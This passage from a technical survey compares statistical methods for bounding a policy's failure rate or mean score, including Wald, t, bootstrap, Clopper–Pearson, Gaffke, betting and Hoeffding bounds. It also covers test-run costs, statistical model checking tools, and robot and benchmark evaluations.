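The zeros in the table are examples of a general failure. Suppose a policy has a cost of c in almost every run, but with probability ε it has the worst possible cost, 1. Its mean cost is c + ε(1 − c). With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, a test of n runs contains no bad run. All the scores are then equal to c, the sample variance is zero, and the Wald, t and percentile bootstrap bounds all equal c, which is below the true mean. Their coverage is therefore at most

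1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

If a bad event happens on average once in 100 million runs, coverage with a million runs is at most 1%. Because the event can be arbitrarily rare, no fixed number of runs gives these methods a positive coverage guarantee over all distributions on the range.

This can happen even when the scores aren't identical. If a policy's cost is normally 0.49 or 0.51, the Wald bound from 100 runs without a bad event is about 0.502. A 2% chance of a bad event with a cost of 1 would raise the true mean to 0.51, and 13% of 100-run tests would contain no such event. Abraham found a distribution on the scores 0, ½ and 1 for which the 95% Student interval from 30 runs covers the mean only 31% of the time.

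However, the known range limits how far a missed event can move the mean. An event with more than a 5% chance of being missed in n runs has a probability of at most about 3/n, so it can move the mean by no more than about that amount. When the scores vary a lot, the normal margin, 1.645σ/√n, is much larger. The two amounts are equal when σ is about 1.8/√n, which is 0.18 for 100 runs and 0.018 for 10,000. Missed events are therefore mainly a problem when the observed scores hardly vary, which is the result developers hope for in a safety test.

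Bahadur and Savage showed that without a known range, the problem affects every method. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) places their result in a wider class of problems where distributions with different means can be almost indistinguishable.

### What the central limit theorem promises

This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which describes what happens as the sample from one fixed distribution grows. For the earlier policy that fails once in 2,000 runs, the error rate of the 95% Wald bound falls from 95% with 100 runs to 37% with 2,000, 6.7% with 20,000 and about 5.8% with 200,000. A policy that fails a tenth as often requires about ten times as many runs to reach the same error rates.

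This is the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence. A method converges pointwise if its coverage approaches 1 − δ for each distribution separately, and uniformly if it does so for all distributions at once. The impossibility result of Derumigny and colleagues for failure rates also applies to methods without finite-sample guarantees. The coverage of these methods cannot converge uniformly at every confidence level.

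The Berry–Esseen theorem adds a limit on the error at each sample size. If σ were known, the probability that the standardized sample mean is below any given value would differ from the normal probability by at most

0.469 · ρ/√n, where ρ = E|X − μ|³/σ³.

For a policy that fails in 2% of runs, ρ is about 6.9, so with 100 runs the theorem limits the error to 32 percentage points. Lowering that limit to one point requires about 104,000 runs, with around 2,100 failures. For small failure rates p, the limit is roughly 0.469/√(np), so it depends on the expected number of failures, np, and the analyst doesn't know p.

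Derumigny and colleagues turn such limits into a guaranteed interval by using the normal quantile for a stricter level, with a further correction because σ is unknown. They assume that the kurtosis is at most some known number, such as 9, the kurtosis of an exponential distribution. The method needs a lot of data. With one standard choice of settings, 5,000 observations give a finite interval at 90% confidence but not at 95%. On exponential data, the guaranteed 90% interval from 5,000 observations covered the mean 98.1% of the time. The ordinary normal interval covered it 90.1% of the time, although the theory could not guarantee that coverage.

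Requiring a kurtosis of at most 9 would also exclude most policies worth certifying, because a failure indicator meets that limit only if the failure rate is between about 9% and 91%. At a failure rate of 2%, the kurtosis is 48. For scores with a known range, Zhu and Duchi describe a construction by Romano and Wolf from 2000 that avoids this assumption. It starts with a band around the whole distribution, similar to Anderson's, and applies a Berry–Esseen bound with the worst variance that the band allows.

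### Skewed scores and Thomas's simulation

The direction of the error depends on the skewness of the scores, γ, which is positive if rare scores lie far above the mean. A refinement of the central limit theorem called an Edgeworth expansion gives the approximate error rates of the 95% Wald and t bounds:

- upper bound: 5% + 11% · γ/√n
- lower bound: 5% − 11% · γ/√n

A sample that misses the high scores has both a low mean and a low standard deviation, so its upper bound adds too small a margin to too low a mean. A sample with too many high scores has a high mean, but its large standard deviation pulls the lower bound down and often prevents an error. For a policy that fails in 2% of runs, γ is 6.9, and the formula gives an error rate of 12.6% for the upper bound with 100 runs, compared with an actual rate of 13.3%.

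Thomas tested the lower bounds on simulated data from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a long upper tail, which resembles the weighted scores he used to evaluate a new policy from old records. He computed 95% lower bounds in a million trials at each of many sample sizes between 5 and 2,000. The t bound was wrong much less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate rose toward 5% as the samples grew. The BCa bound's error rate was somewhat above 5% but close to it at most sample sizes.

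The t bound is cautious in this simulation because it is a lower bound and the gamma distribution has a long upper tail, with a skewness of 1.4. With 100 values, the formula gives an error rate of about 3.4% for the lower bound and 6.6% for an upper bound. The result is reassuring for bounding a reward with a long upper tail from below. It would be a mistake to rely on it when bounding a failure rate from above, because a long upper tail then makes errors more frequent. Two-sided coverage can be close to nominal despite this problem, because the excess errors at one end largely cancel the missing errors at the other.

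### Small language-model benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined how these errors affect tests of language models. Analysts often compute normal intervals for a model's accuracy, even on specialized benchmarks with fewer than a hundred questions. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal intervals went above 100%, and others had zero width because the model got every question right or every question wrong.

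Their main simulation drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each one, it generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes, 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, or 80,000 sets in total. Bowyer and colleagues then measured how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy:

| Method | Coverage found |
|---|---|
| Normal | too low in small samples; 92.5% at a nominal 95% with 100 questions |
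| Percentile bootstrap | also too low |
| Wilson | close to the stated level, even in small samples |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | close to the stated level, even in small samples |
| Clopper–Pearson | above the stated level |

They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too conservative.

Much of the normal interval's failure comes from tests where the answers are all correct or all wrong, which give an interval of zero width. If the true accuracy is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of correct answers from 0 to n is equally likely, so this happens in 2/(n + 1) of tests, which is half of tests with 3 questions and 2% of tests with 100. Coverage also varies widely between models around the average of 92.5%. For a model with a true accuracy of 99%, the normal interval from 100 questions covers the truth only 63% of the time.

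The simulation favors the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, so average coverage must equal the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues checked other distributions of the true accuracy and found that the Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples, but this problem faded quickly with more data. They also tried fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%, which are realistic for benchmarks, but safety certificates often concern failure rates of 1% or less, where the choice of prior matters more.

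They also studied questions that come in groups, such as several questions about the same text. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size, again on data generated from that model. They accept that normal intervals work when their assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to know in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

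*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) partly confirms these recommendations with separate simulations for fewer than 100 items. It also recommends Wilson's interval for a single accuracy. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all settings. For graded scores, the only exception was a smoothed bootstrap, whose intervals became increasingly conservative as samples grew.

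Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo disagree about how to compare two models on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that an adjusted Wald interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster, while the Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 questions. The worst case was taken only over the simulated scenarios, so even the adjusted Wald interval has no guarantee for a distribution outside them.

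### When an approximate bound is good enough

By the same formulas, the extra error from skewness is below one percentage point if n is more than about 120γ². For scores with a skewness of 1, that is 120 runs. For a failure indicator, it means roughly 120 expected failures, far fewer than the 2,100 that the Berry–Esseen theorem requires for its guarantee. A company that compares hundreds of versions of a product, each with thousands of ordinary outcomes, can expect an error rate close to 5% over all its comparisons. If it can easily reverse an occasional wrong choice, it has little reason to use a bound with a stronger guarantee.

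The weak point is that the analyst has to know γ. The sample skewness comes from the same data as the sample variance, so it can also miss the rare event. A policy that fails in 2% of runs completes 30 runs without a failure 55% of the time, although according to Thomas, statisticians often consider 30 observations enough to treat the sample mean as normal. When that happens, nothing in the scores shows that the rule does not apply. An analyst who relies on an approximate bound needs a reason from outside the sample to think that rare, very bad outcomes are impossible.

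The main reason to take this risk used to be a narrower interval. That reason is now weaker for the mean of independent bounded scores, because Gaffke's interval becomes as narrow as the normal interval in large samples. Approximate methods remain useful for quantities that are not simple averages, such as the F₁ score, which combines two kinds of classification error. Thomas used BCa for another such quantity, a weighted estimate whose weights depend on the whole sample. Student's t-test is also common inside safe learning algorithms, which have to compute a bound for many candidate policies during training.

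## What the guarantee costs in width, test runs and computing time

After 2 failures in 100 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate ranges from 4.3% to 14.5%, depending on the method. The table also shows the bounds for the graded test, in which 50 runs score 0.4 and 50 score 0.6.

| Method | Guaranteed coverage | 2 failures in 100 runs | 50 runs at 0.4, 50 at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | no | 4.3% | 51.6% |
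| Student's t | no | 4.3% | 51.7% |
| Percentile bootstrap | no | 5% | 51.6% |
| Wilson | no | 5.9% | only for 0/1 scores |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | no | 6.1% | needs a different prior |
| Clopper–Pearson | yes | 6.2% | only for 0/1 scores |
| Gaffke | yes | 6.2% | 52.3% |
| SymPol | yes | 7.4% | 52.5% |
| Bentkus | yes | 7.4% | 61% |
| Optimized betting | yes | 7.5% | 52.5% |
| Hoeffding, relative-entropy form | yes | 7.5% | 62.1% |
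| Anderson | yes | 14.2% | 57.3% |
| Hoeffding, square-root form | yes | 14.2% | 62.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | yes | 14.5% | 61.4% |

Gaffke's bound is the lowest guaranteed bound in both columns. The relative-entropy form of Hoeffding's inequality is 1.3 percentage points higher for the failure test and almost 10 points higher for the graded test. After 2 failures, Gaffke's bound is 0.3 points higher than Wilson's, which has no guarantee. The Wald bound is much lower, but its error rate can be far above 5%.

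### Nine intervals on the scores 0, ½ and 1

Two samples cannot show how a method performs in general. Abraham compared nine methods for computing two-sided 95% intervals on 3,321 distributions of scores that can be 0, ½ or 1, with probabilities in multiples of 1/80. For 5, 10 and 30 runs, Abraham calculated the coverage by listing every possible outcome. The table gives each method's lowest coverage over all the distributions and its average width, where a width of 1 is the whole range.

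| Interval | Lowest coverage, 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | Mean width, 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting | 99.1% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
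| Student's t | 6.1% | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 |
| Wald | 6.1% | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.454 | 0.378 | 0.237 |
| Profile likelihood | 44.6% | 47.7% | 49.3% | 0.474 | 0.377 | 0.236 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.490 | 0.377 | 0.234 |

Gaffke's interval is the shortest of the five exact ones. Its mean width is 17 to 20% below that of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting interval and 19 to 37% below that of Anderson's. With 30 runs, its lowest coverage is 95.4%, close to the guaranteed 95%. The betting interval's 94.6% is consistent with its guarantee, because Abraham used a grid of candidate means and averaged the coverage over eight random orders of the runs. With 10 runs or fewer, the empirical Bernstein interval always spans the whole range, so it gives no information about the policy.

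The 31.4% for Student's t is 1 − (79/80)³⁰, the chance of seeing an event with probability 1/80, the rarest on the grid, at least once in 30 runs. If the event never occurs, the Student and Wald intervals both have zero width. A finer grid would lower the figure, to at most 3% with steps of 1/1,000 and towards zero as the steps shrink further. Because the figure depends on the grid, it does not measure the coverage that a typical user gets.

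The Bayesian interval gets zeros because it always starts slightly above 0, so it misses the mean of a policy that always scores 0. These zeros are less worrying than they look, because the error is tiny and, if the score measures harm, the interval overstates the harm.

Budde and colleagues measured coverage on more typical problems. They took 44 test cases from a public collection of probabilistic models, simulated 1,000 runs of each, and repeated this 5,000 times. The normal interval covered the true mean 94.6% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst case, and its coverage was significantly below 95% in 10 of the 44 cases. Student's t interval did about equally well. Hoeffding's interval always contained the true mean, and the lowest coverage of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz interval, a form of Anderson's, was 99.9%.

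On these models, the approximate methods thus erred somewhat more often than allowed, while the two exact methods almost never erred. But Budde and colleagues also built a model in which an outcome with probability 1 in 1,000 dominates the mean reward. On that model, the normal interval from 500 runs covered the mean only 39% of the time, which is again the chance of seeing the rare outcome at least once.

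Abraham's widths also show how much width the guarantee adds on average. Gaffke's interval is 5 to 7% wider than Student's. It is 43% wider than the Wald interval with 5 runs and 13% wider with 30. These averages give equal weight to all 3,321 distributions, most of which have far more spread than the failures of a reliable policy.

### Runs needed to certify a failure rate

A wide interval means more testing for a developer. The next table shows how many failure-free runs each method needs before its 95% upper bound falls to 1% or 0.1%.

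| Method | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson (approximate) | 268 | 2,703 |
| Clopper–Pearson, Gaffke, SymPol, optimized betting, relative entropy | 299 | 2,995 |
| Bentkus | 398 | 3,994 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 862 | 8,609 |
| Hoeffding, square-root form | 14,979 | 1,497,867 |

Hoeffding's margin shrinks like 1/√n, so a limit ten times stricter takes a hundred times as many runs. For the other methods, the bound after a test without failures shrinks like 1/n, so ten times as many runs are enough. At 95% confidence, no exact method without added randomness can certify a limit of 1% with fewer than 299 runs. Voráček and Orabona note that no method can give a short interval for an arbitrary distribution unless the number of runs is much larger than ln(1/δ), which is about 3 at 95% confidence.

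Hoeffding's 14,979 runs are also unrealistic because hardly any policy would complete them all without a failure. Even a policy with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, would have about a 3 in 10 million chance of doing so.

The same problem affects shorter tests to a lesser degree, so a developer may prefer a longer test that allows some failures. With Clopper–Pearson and a limit of 1%, the options are:

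| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a policy with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Roughly doubling the number of test runs reduces the chance of rejecting this good policy from 26% to 3%. The developer has to choose one of these plans before testing, because trying them in turn would give an unsafe policy three chances to pass. With the relative-entropy bound, a plan that allows 2 failures needs 767 runs, 22% more than with Clopper–Pearson.

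Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than tightening the failure limit. Lowering the error level from 5% to 0.1% raises the number of failure-free runs required from 299 to 688, whereas lowering the failure limit by the same factor of 50 would take about 50 times as many runs. This helps when one certificate depends on many estimates that have to share the error level. If 100 estimates share an error level of 5%, each needs about 2.5 times as many runs as it would alone.

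Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft's *What Are the Odds?* (2024) studied a problem of this kind, in which software estimates every transition probability of a system and then calculates how likely the system is to reach its goal. Existing tools divided the error level equally among all transitions and applied Hoeffding's inequality to each. Meggendorfer and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with tighter bounds and removed unnecessary estimates. A step needs no estimate if it has only one possible outcome or cannot affect the chance of reaching the goal, and a step with two possible outcomes needs only one estimate. Together, these changes reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

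### How the spread of the scores changes the cost

Some users want to estimate a mean to within a given distance, whatever the mean is. For a success rate, Clopper–Pearson needs the most runs when the observed rate is 50%, as Meggendorfer and colleagues proved, so planning for that case is always enough. Budde and colleagues calculated that a 95% interval with a half-width of one percentage point takes at most 9,701 runs with Clopper–Pearson and 18,445 with Hoeffding. The normal interval would need 9,604, so here Clopper–Pearson's guarantee adds only 97 runs, or 1%.

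This small difference arises because Gaffke's method, which equals Clopper–Pearson here, adds an extra score at each end, widening the interval by about 1/n in total. Offsetting this takes about 1/ε extra runs, where ε is the desired half-width, so about 100 for a half-width of 0.01. These approximations are accurate when the sample is large and the scores vary a fair amount.

Hoeffding's inequality is more expensive because it always assumes the largest possible variance. At 95% confidence, a one-sided Hoeffding bound needs 0.55/σ² times as many runs as the normal bound to reach the same margin:

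| Scores | Standard deviation σ | Runs compared with the normal bound |
|---|---|---|
| Half 0, half 1 | 0.50 | 2.2 times |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 6.6 times |
| 0/1 with a failure rate of 2% | 0.14 | 28 times |
| Half 0.4, half 0.6 | 0.10 | 55 times |
| 0/1 with a failure rate of 0.1% | 0.03 | 554 times |

The factor of 2.2 in the first row comes from the exponential argument in Hoeffding's proof. It shrinks as the error level falls, reaching 1.4 at an error level of 0.1%. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the corresponding factor for a corrected version of Wilson's interval also shrinks as the error level falls, but always stays above 1. They also found that the corrected interval is shorter than Clopper–Pearson for success rates near 50%, and longer near 0% or 100%. They treated its coverage as guaranteed, but Budde and colleagues later reported that it can fall slightly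 short for rates near 0% or 100%, so Clopper–Pearson is safer for certifying rare failures.

For optimized betting and SymPol, the factor in large samples is 2.2 whatever the variance. Simulations by Ming and colleagues show a similar factor in moderate samples. When scores were exponentially distributed with a mean of 1.2, Gaffke's test rejected a mean of 1 in 29% of samples of 50 scores, and SymPol needed 100 scores to do as well.

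Anderson's bound falls between these methods and Hoeffding's. On the 44 models of Budde and colleagues, with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's interval was on average 1.72 times as wide as the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz interval. Hoeffding's method would need about three times as many runs to match that width. The ratio of the widths cannot exceed 2, and it was close to that limit partly because the known ranges of the rewards were much wider than the ranges that occurred in the runs.

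Developers usually don't know the spread in advance, and planning for the worst case often takes far more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues describe a valid compromise in which the developer uses part of the error level for a rough first estimate, then plans a second test for the worst rate still plausible. Suppose 10 of the first 500 runs fail, and the developer uses 1 of the 5 percentage points of error for this estimate. The failure rate is then at most about 4.2%, and a second test of roughly 1,800 runs is enough for a half-width of one point. The total is about 2,300 runs instead of 9,701.

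### Gaffke's interval and its closest competitors

Ming and colleagues compared the widths of five exact 95% intervals: Gaffke's, SymPol, optimized betting, the betting interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, and STaR-Bets. They tested them on failure indicators with rates of 10% and 50%, evenly spread scores, and two distributions with less spread. Gaffke's interval was the shortest in every case, and the second shortest varied. Each result is an average over only five samples, which is too few to rank methods with similar widths. Gaffke's interval lies inside the SymPol and optimized betting intervals on every sample, so the comparison with those two did not need a simulation.

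They made a larger comparison with the empirical Berry–Esseen interval from Austern and Mackey's *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation* (2022). That method uses a small part of the error level to find a range for the unknown standard deviation, then takes the widest margin that any value in the range would require. It is exact and, like Gaffke's interval, becomes as narrow as the normal interval in the limit of large samples. The table compares the average widths of both intervals with the width of a normal interval computed from the true standard deviation.

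| Scores | Runs | Normal, σ known | Gaffke | Empirical Berry–Esseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 with a rate of 50% | 100 | 0.196 | 0.202 | 0.251 |
| | 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.074 |
| 0/1 with a rate of 10% | 100 | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.223 |
| | 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.070 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 100 | 0.113 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| | 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.066 |
| Concentrated around 0.5 (σ = 0.08) | 100 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.211 |
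| | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.037 |

With 1,000 runs, Gaffke's interval is at most 3% wider than the normal one for the first three kinds of scores and 13% wider for the concentrated scores. With 100 runs, the difference is again largest for the concentrated scores, at 57%.

Across all the simulations, the Berry–Esseen interval was between 1.18 and 4.40 times as wide as Gaffke's. Part of this gap arises because Ming and colleagues saved time by trying only 11 values of the standard deviation instead of searching over all of them. Compared with a full search, this made the half-width 0.0105 too large in a sample of 100 and 0.0091 too large in a sample of 500. An error of 0.009 would account for half of the reported width for the concentrated scores with 1,000 runs. Some of the results also come from only 250 simulated samples. Gaffke's interval is clearly narrower, but exactly how much narrower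 is uncertain for scores with little spread.

Refining Gaffke's interval itself seems to offer little further gain. Ming and colleagues tested their improved version on 10,000 samples from each of three continuous distributions, with 3, 5 and 10 scores per sample, and found no measurable difference. On a distribution they designed to favor the improvement, the average width fell by at most 0.002%. Other refinements might do better.

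### Computing time and the price of a run

The reported computing times come from different machines, so only large differences between them matter:

| Method | Work for one interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, Wald, Wilson | one formula | negligible |
| Clopper–Pearson | one beta quantile per endpoint | about 0.02 milliseconds |
| Gaffke, a few different scores | numerical integration | 0.15 to 0.3 milliseconds |
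| Bootstrap, 2,000 resamples of 1,000 scores | 2 million random draws | a fraction of a second |
| Betting, 1,000 runs | a game for each of 1,000 candidate means | 0.08 to 197 seconds |
| Phan and colleagues, 50 runs | 10,000 optimization problems | a few seconds |

Gaffke's interval takes longer to compute when there are many different scores. If 1,000 scores are all different, each endpoint takes roughly half a million small calculations, which is still fast.

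Computing times for betting vary so much because the rules for choosing the stake differ. The slowest rule uses the stake with the fastest expected growth, which can mean solving an equation for every run and every candidate mean, or a million equations in this case. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas replace the equation with a simple formula that gives a larger stake when the candidate is far from the average score so far and when the scores vary little. They also offer a shortcut that chooses stakes only against the current ends of the interval. With 1,000 evenly spaced candidates, the answer is accurate only to 0.1 percentage points, which is too coarse for certifying a failure rate of 0.1%.

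Software can do most of the computation for Phan and colleagues' bound in advance, because the bound depends on the sample only through the function T that ranks samples. A table of bounds for different values of T can then replace the simulation.

Speed matters when an algorithm has to check many policies. For 10,000 policies, Gaffke's interval takes about 3 seconds, a betting method that takes a quarter of a second per policy takes 42 minutes, and simulating the bound of Phan and colleagues from scratch takes several hours.

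When a developer certifies a single policy, the runs themselves usually cost far more than the calculation. Suppose that one run takes 2 minutes on a robot, costs $2 with a language-model agent, or takes 10 milliseconds in a simulator. A test without failures then costs:

| | Limit of 1%, Clopper–Pearson | Limit of 1%, Hoeffding | Limit of 0.1%, Clopper–Pearson | Limit of 0.1%, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
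| Robot | 10 hours | 3 weeks | 4 days | 5.7 years |
| Language-model agent | $600 | $30,000 | $6,000 | $3 million |
| Simulator | 3 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 4 hours |

Even the slowest betting calculation takes 197 seconds, less than the time for two runs on this robot, so it would be worth doing if it saved two runs. In simulation, too, the calculations often take less time than the runs. Budde and colleagues found that the statistical calculations took negligible time compared with simulating the runs. When they used Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of runs for a required precision, 39 of their 44 test cases were unfinished after ten minutes.

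## Certifying a policy from its own test runs

The most direct way to certify a policy is to run it many times under the conditions of interest and compute a bound from the results. Much of the certificate's value depends on decisions the certifier makes before the first run.

### From test plan to certificate

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the policy, including its software version and settings.
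2. Fix the conditions, by stating how to draw the task, starting state and disturbances for each run.
3. Define what counts as a failure, or define a graded score and its range.
4. Choose the error level δ, the failure limit, the number of runs and the type of bound.
5. Carry out all the runs independently and count every one of them.
6. Compute the bound, and approve the policy if the bound is within the limit.

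Failure can be hard to define. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of the three researchers present considered the run a failure and the third a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behavior write detailed criteria in advance and that someone else judge the runs.

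A graded score also needs a range that the certifier can justify. A robot's tracking error has no natural maximum, but *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that limits on the robot's speed and workspace can justify one.

Small changes in test conditions can have large effects on a policy's success rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the lab was reorganized, they repeated the test from the same starting positions, and the policy succeeded in 0 of 8 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% lower bound on the success rate was 44% before the reorganization, and the 95% upper bound was 31% after it. Both bounds can be correct because they apply to different conditions.

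Vincent and colleagues advise writing down, before testing, the number of runs and the rule for drawing starting conditions. They also warn against letting conditions change between runs, for example as the sun sets.

Suppose a policy completes 299 runs without a failure and the limit on its failure rate is 1%. The certificate could then read: "Version 3 of the policy had no failures, as defined in the test plan, in 299 independent runs on tasks drawn at random from the plan's task list. A method that is wrong in at most 5% of such tests gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate for these tasks." The certificate does not cover version 4 or other tasks. It also doesn't guarantee a 99% success rate on each task, since a policy that always fails on one task in a hundred and always succeeds on the rest has an overall failure rate of 1%.

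A policy that fails certification may still be safe. Budde and colleagues describe a test with three possible answers: yes if the whole confidence interval for the failure probability is below the limit, no if it is all above, and unknown otherwise. After 2 failures in 100 runs, the 95% interval is 0.24% to 7.0%, so the answer for a limit of 5% is unknown.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies this procedure to a computer model of a system, such as a communication protocol or a robot with its controller. The model defines the probability of each possible next state. The software simulates many random runs, records whether each one reaches a specified goal or how much reward it collects, and computes a confidence interval. The main alternative, probabilistic model checking, explores every possible state. This becomes impractical when there are too many states,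 whereas a simulation only has to store the current one.

If a learned policy chooses the actions, the software can simulate the policy and the model together as one system. The resulting interval describes the policy's behavior in the model, and the real system may behave differently.

Budde and colleagues use the word "sound" for exact methods. They surveyed the default methods of 11 tools, including an earlier version of their own tool, MODES:

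| Quantity and what the user specifies | Tools that support it | Tools with a sound default |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, number of runs | 8 | 5 |
| Probability, required precision | 10 | 2 |
| Expected reward, number of runs | 5 | 2 |
| Expected reward, required precision | 6 | 1 |

The unsound defaults include normal, Student's t and Wilson intervals. Most of the sound defaults use Hoeffding's inequality or Okamoto's 1959 version for proportions, both of which require more runs than necessary.

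When the user specifies a precision, many tools recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, as used in UPPAAL SMC. An early streak of successes or failures narrows the interval, so the tool is more likely to stop when its estimate is misleading. On the 44 test cases of Budde and colleagues, this stopping rule with a normal interval averaged 93.7% coverage, but only 72.3% in the worst case.

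To estimate a probability, they recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, with the number of runs calculated in advance for the worst case, a success rate of 50%. To estimate an expected reward, they recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz interval when the number of runs is fixed, and Hoeffding's inequality when the precision is fixed. Both reward methods require a known range for the total reward of a run. If a run lasts at most c steps and no state gives a reward above r, the total is at most (c + 1)r, because the starting state also counts.

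Runs without a step limit are harder to certify because their total reward may have no upper limit. Suppose a system earns 1 point per step and stops after each step with probability ½. Its expected total is 2, but its total has no upper limit. Budde and colleagues proved that a valid interval still exists if the user knows limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward. Their method sets aside very long runs, which contribute very little to the mean. It is useless in practice because, even for a system with 5 states and no transition probability below 5%, it only sets aside runs of more than 500 million steps.

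MODES therefore reports only a lower bound in such cases. It replaces the highest rewards with 0 (the top 4.3% for 1,000 runs at 95% confidence) and then averages all the rewards. In the experiments, using ten times as many runs shrank the gap between the bound and the true mean by an average factor of 2.6. A lower bound helps only if the reward measures something good, since certifying that damage is low takes an upper bound, which requires a known maximum.

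### Robot trials

The procedure takes a lot of labor on physical robots because someone usually has to reset the scene after every run. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials.

In 2024, Vincent and colleagues used an exact bound to evaluate a policy from few test runs. The policy had been trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, and they tested it 50 times in each of two new settings. With no other red object in view, it succeeded 38 times, which gave a 95% lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With a second red object in view, it succeeded 4 times, and the bound was 3.5%. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could therefore deploy the policy in the first setting but not in the second.

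They also checked their bounds in simulation, using five tasks with altered object or background colors. For each task, they computed 100 bounds from 40 runs each and compared them with the success rate in 1,000 runs. Depending on the task, 90% to 97% of the bounds were correct. The 90% is below the guaranteed 95%, but with only 100 bounds per task, there is about a 13% chance that at least one of five tasks does this badly. The effects of the color changes were hard to predict. A green can and a beige floor greatly lowered one policy's success rate, while a blue cube made little difference to another's.

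*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a much larger evaluation with nearly 2,700 real runs. The evaluators did not know which policy they were testing, the policies ran in random order, and an image overlay helped the evaluators recreate each starting scene. A separate group rechecked about 27% of the runs and found a discrepancy of 2.3% in the recorded successes. No confidence bound corrects for such errors. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing success rates of 50% and 80%, but it would make a claimed failure limit of 1% meaningless.

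Despite this care, the study reports Bayesian posterior distributions with a uniform prior rather than exact intervals, partly because readers often wrongly assume that two policies with overlapping intervals cannot differ significantly. It compares success rates using a sequential test with a guaranteed error rate. For partial task completion, it uses Welch's t-test, a version of Student's t-test that allows groups to have different variances. As the study notes, this test does not control the error rate, so it relies on samples of about 50 or more to limit the problem.

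Robot studies from October 2026 still use different methods. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) follows the Toyota protocol, which uses a uniform prior. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) estimates a standard error from 10,000 bootstrap samples and multiplies it by 1.96. For success-or-failure data, this approximates the Wald interval, which is faster to compute directly from its formula.

RoboArena has collected thousands of runs at seven institutions, but according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), it publishes neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The survey estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment, operators or a continuous period of operation.

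### What a benchmark score can support

Simulated benchmarks make large samples practical, but published results often omit the information needed to judge them. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, examined claims that a new policy had beaten the previous best. Because most papers publish only average scores, Jiang and colleagues checked whether the improvement would be significant at the 5% level for every set of individual results consistent with those averages. This was true of 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO, a very popular benchmark, and 73.7% of those on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other improvements may be real, but readers cannot confirm them from the published averages.

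Even a precise score may not measure the intended ability. LIBERO is supposed to test whether a robot can follow instructions in words. Jiang and colleagues built a small model that cannot read and looks up each task by number. It scored between 98.8% and 100% on three of the four task suites, within one percentage point of the best published results. An exact bound on this model's success rate would be correct but would not show that the model understands instructions.

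They also tested how scores change with the test conditions. Drawing new starting states from LIBERO's own generator changed success rates by less than one percentage point. On CALVIN, another benchmark, moving the blocks to new positions within the range used in training lowered one policy's average from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of 5. A certificate covers new draws from the tested distribution, as in the LIBERO experiment, but the new block positions on CALVIN form a different distribution and would need their own test.

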